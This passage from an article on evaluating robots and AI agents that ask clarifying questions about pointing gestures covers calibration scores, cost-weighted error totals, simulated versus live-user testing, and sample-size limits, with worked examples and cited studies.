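| Questions on ambiguous cases | Share of ambiguous cases in which the agent asks |
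| Questions on clear cases | Share of clear cases in which the agent asks |
| Wrong actions | Number of cases in which the agent acts on the wrong thing, takes in too much or too little, or does the wrong thing to it |
| Total cost | Questions × cost of a question + wrong actions × cost of an error |

Lower values are better for negative log-likelihood and the Brier score. Suppose the left bottle is the right choice in 54% of a group of similar scenes. One robot assigns the left bottle a probability of 0.54 every time, and another assigns it 0.99.

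| | Belief of 0.54 | Belief of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54% | 54% |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.69 | 2.12 |
| Brier score | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Accuracy can't distinguish the two robots, although the second would almost never ask. Negative log-likelihood penalises near-certain mistakes most heavily. One wrong choice made with a belief of 0.99 adds 4.6 to the sum, and a belief of exactly zero in the right candidate makes the average infinite. The Brier score can't exceed 2 for any case, so a few bad misses affect it less, but it barely distinguishes a belief of 0.01 in the right candidate from one of 0.0001. Both scores are worth reporting.

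When an agent wrongly answers a question about something a person pointed at, a separate score for whether it found the right object helps to locate the fault. *Plug-and-Play Clarifier* (2025) scores finding the object and answering the question separately, using 500 examples of pointing filmed with smart glasses.

Tests should also report how often the agent asks for clarification in ambiguous cases alongside how often it asks in clear ones. An agent that asks in 96% of ambiguous cases may be able to tell the two apart, or it may ask about almost everything.

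Derner's results show why an agent should be judged on its total loss from all errors. CATWAY is a set of rules that uses a language model's calibrated probabilities to decide whether a robot should carry out, question or refuse a typed instruction. Derner assigned a loss to each kind of error, such as 1 for questioning a clear instruction, 5 for carrying out an ambiguous one and 20 for carrying out an unsafe one. On household instructions, CATWAY carried out 72% of the clear ones at once, compared with 92% for a model that chose among the three responses directly. But CATWAY's average loss over all instructions was 0.28, compared with 0.83 for the simpler method.

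### Two agents and a hundred requests

Suppose two agents face 50 clear gestures and 50 ambiguous ones, each with two candidates. Agent A never asks for clarification. It gets every clear case right and guesses correctly in half of the ambiguous ones. Agent B asks for clarification in 48 of the ambiguous cases and 8 of the clear ones. It guesses wrong in one of the two ambiguous cases where it doesn't ask, and it mishears one answer.

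| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on ambiguous cases | 0 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Questions on clear cases | 0 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Wrong actions | 25 | 2 |
| Total cost if a question costs 1 and an error costs 1 | 25 | 58 |
| Total cost if a question costs 1 and an error costs 10 | 250 | 76 |

Agent A is cheaper when an error costs no more than a question, and Agent B is much cheaper when an error costs ten times as much. If an error costs *e*, the two agents cost the same when

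25*e* = 56 + 2*e*

which gives *e* = 56/23, or about 2.4. Agent A suits an editor in which the user can fix an error with one key, and Agent B suits one that destroys the rows.

The result also depends on how many cases are ambiguous. According to *AmbiK*, clarifications make up about 4% of spontaneous conversation and 11% of exchanges in which one person instructs another. If only 10 of the 100 gestures were ambiguous and both agents kept the same error and question rates, Agent A would make 5 errors. Agent B would make 0.4 on average and ask 24 questions, 14 of them about clear gestures. Agent B would then be the better choice only if an error were more than 5.2 times as bad as a question. A test with equal numbers of clear and ambiguous cases is good for measuring the rates, but the designer should recalculate the total for the mix expected in use.

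A fixed formula can hide this choice. *PACT* (2026) scores a robot's help as its accuracy divided by one plus the number of questions per step. If each request counts as one step, Agent A scores 0.75 and Agent B scores 0.98/1.56, or 0.63. Agent A scores higher whether an error means a second trip to the shelf or a lost invoice. Total cost is the better measure, as long as the report also gives the separate counts so readers can apply their own costs.

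The calculation covers complete requests, including any errors the agent makes after the user answers its question. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) similarly evaluates an agent's whole policy for asking questions. Many earlier tests scored each question by itself, which misses cases where an agent asks a good question and then ignores the reply.

### What each kind of test can show

| Test | What it can show | What it misses |
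|---|---|---|
| Recorded gestures | How well different agents read exactly the same gestures | How the person would respond to the agent |
| Simulation | The effect of changing one thing, over thousands of cases | Errors and habits that the designer left out |
| Scripted answers | Whether the agent asks, and whether it uses the reply | Whether a person would understand the question |
| Live users | Whether people understand, answer and tolerate the agent | Small effects and rare errors |

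Recordings are the best way to compare how agents first interpret a gesture, because every agent sees the same arm from the same place. They can't show how an agent and a person clear up a misunderstanding, because the person in a recording can't react when the robot reaches for the wrong bottle.

The exact target of a simulated gesture is known, but gains on simulated images can shrink on real ones. Li and colleagues found that training on simulated pointing raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score by 23 points on new simulated images and 14 on real ones. For the older LLaVA-1.5-7B, the gains were 24 and 7 points. A developer who tested only in simulation would have thought the two models improved about equally.

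*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) concludes that simulated users make agents look more successful than they are. In the study, 451 people played the customer in 165 airline and shop tasks, a role usually given to language models. Compared with people, the 31 models tested were too cooperative, gave too much information at the start, and seldom showed real uncertainty or complained about mistakes. On a scale of 0 to 100 for resemblance to people, the best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

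*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found a less uniform error with users in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on the hardest ones. Changing the model that played the user shifted the agent's success rate by up to 9 points, which is as large as many of the reported differences between agents. Both studies used typed conversation. With gestures, a simulated user that replies "the green one on the left" would hide an agent's trouble with a person who just repeats "that one."

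Scripted answers avoid some of this variation, but they can reward bad questions. In EgoUseBench, the first question about an ambiguous request gets the same helpful reply however it is worded. In the mock-home study by Oyama and colleagues, GPT-4o repeatedly asked "What is the object used for?" An agent that asked this in EgoUseBench would still learn which object the user meant. A better script would store each candidate's colour, position and other features, and answer only the question asked.

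Only a test with live users can show whether the agent's questions are easy to answer, whether people notice a wrong preview, and how soon they give up. A live study should use requests whose outcome matters to the participants, unlike the requests in Whitney and colleagues' study.

### Small samples

Live robot studies are slow, so most are small. Lu and colleagues' robot produced only two more correct plans in 24 trials when it asked questions. If the measured success rates were the true ones, an 80% chance of detecting that difference would require roughly 250 trials with questions and as many without.

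Researchers can calculate in advance how many people a study needs. *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) recruited 32 people after calculating that 27 or 28 would give an 80% chance of detecting a medium-to-large effect, but it could easily have missed a smaller one. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) did the calculation afterwards and found that an experiment with 25 people would clearly support one of its main hypotheses only 41% of the time. The chance was about 90% for another measure with a stronger effect, so a small study can still detect large effects.

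Small tests of software have the same problem. CATWAY did significantly better than three simpler methods in all 18 comparisons on 441 household instructions. Derner then tested it, without readjusting it, on about 90 instructions for each of two other robots. It outperformed the simpler methods in 15 of 18 comparisons for the first robot, none of them significant, and in 17 of 18 for the second, four of them significant. EgoUseBench has 28 Clarify tasks, so one task changes a model's score by 3.6 points. Terra succeeded on 23 of them, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 64% to 92%.

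The same model can also succeed at a task in one run and fail it in another. When Chen and colleagues ran 92 versions of their combined tasks three times, Gemini had mixed results on 17 of them and DeepSeek on 24. A difference of one or two tasks in a single run is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better.

Tests for rare, serious errors need to be the largest. CATWAY carried out none of 142 unsafe instructions, but its true error rate could still be as high as 2.1%. At that rate, a robot given one unsafe instruction a day would carry one out about every seven weeks.

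Collecting more gestures from each person helps only up to a point. If 20 people each point 50 times, the test has 1,000 gestures, but one person who always points with a bent arm can account for 50 of the errors. The unit of analysis should therefore be the person, much as Chen and colleagues used recordings and Derner used groups of matched instructions. For a household robot, ten gestures from each of 100 people would be more informative than 50 from each of 20.
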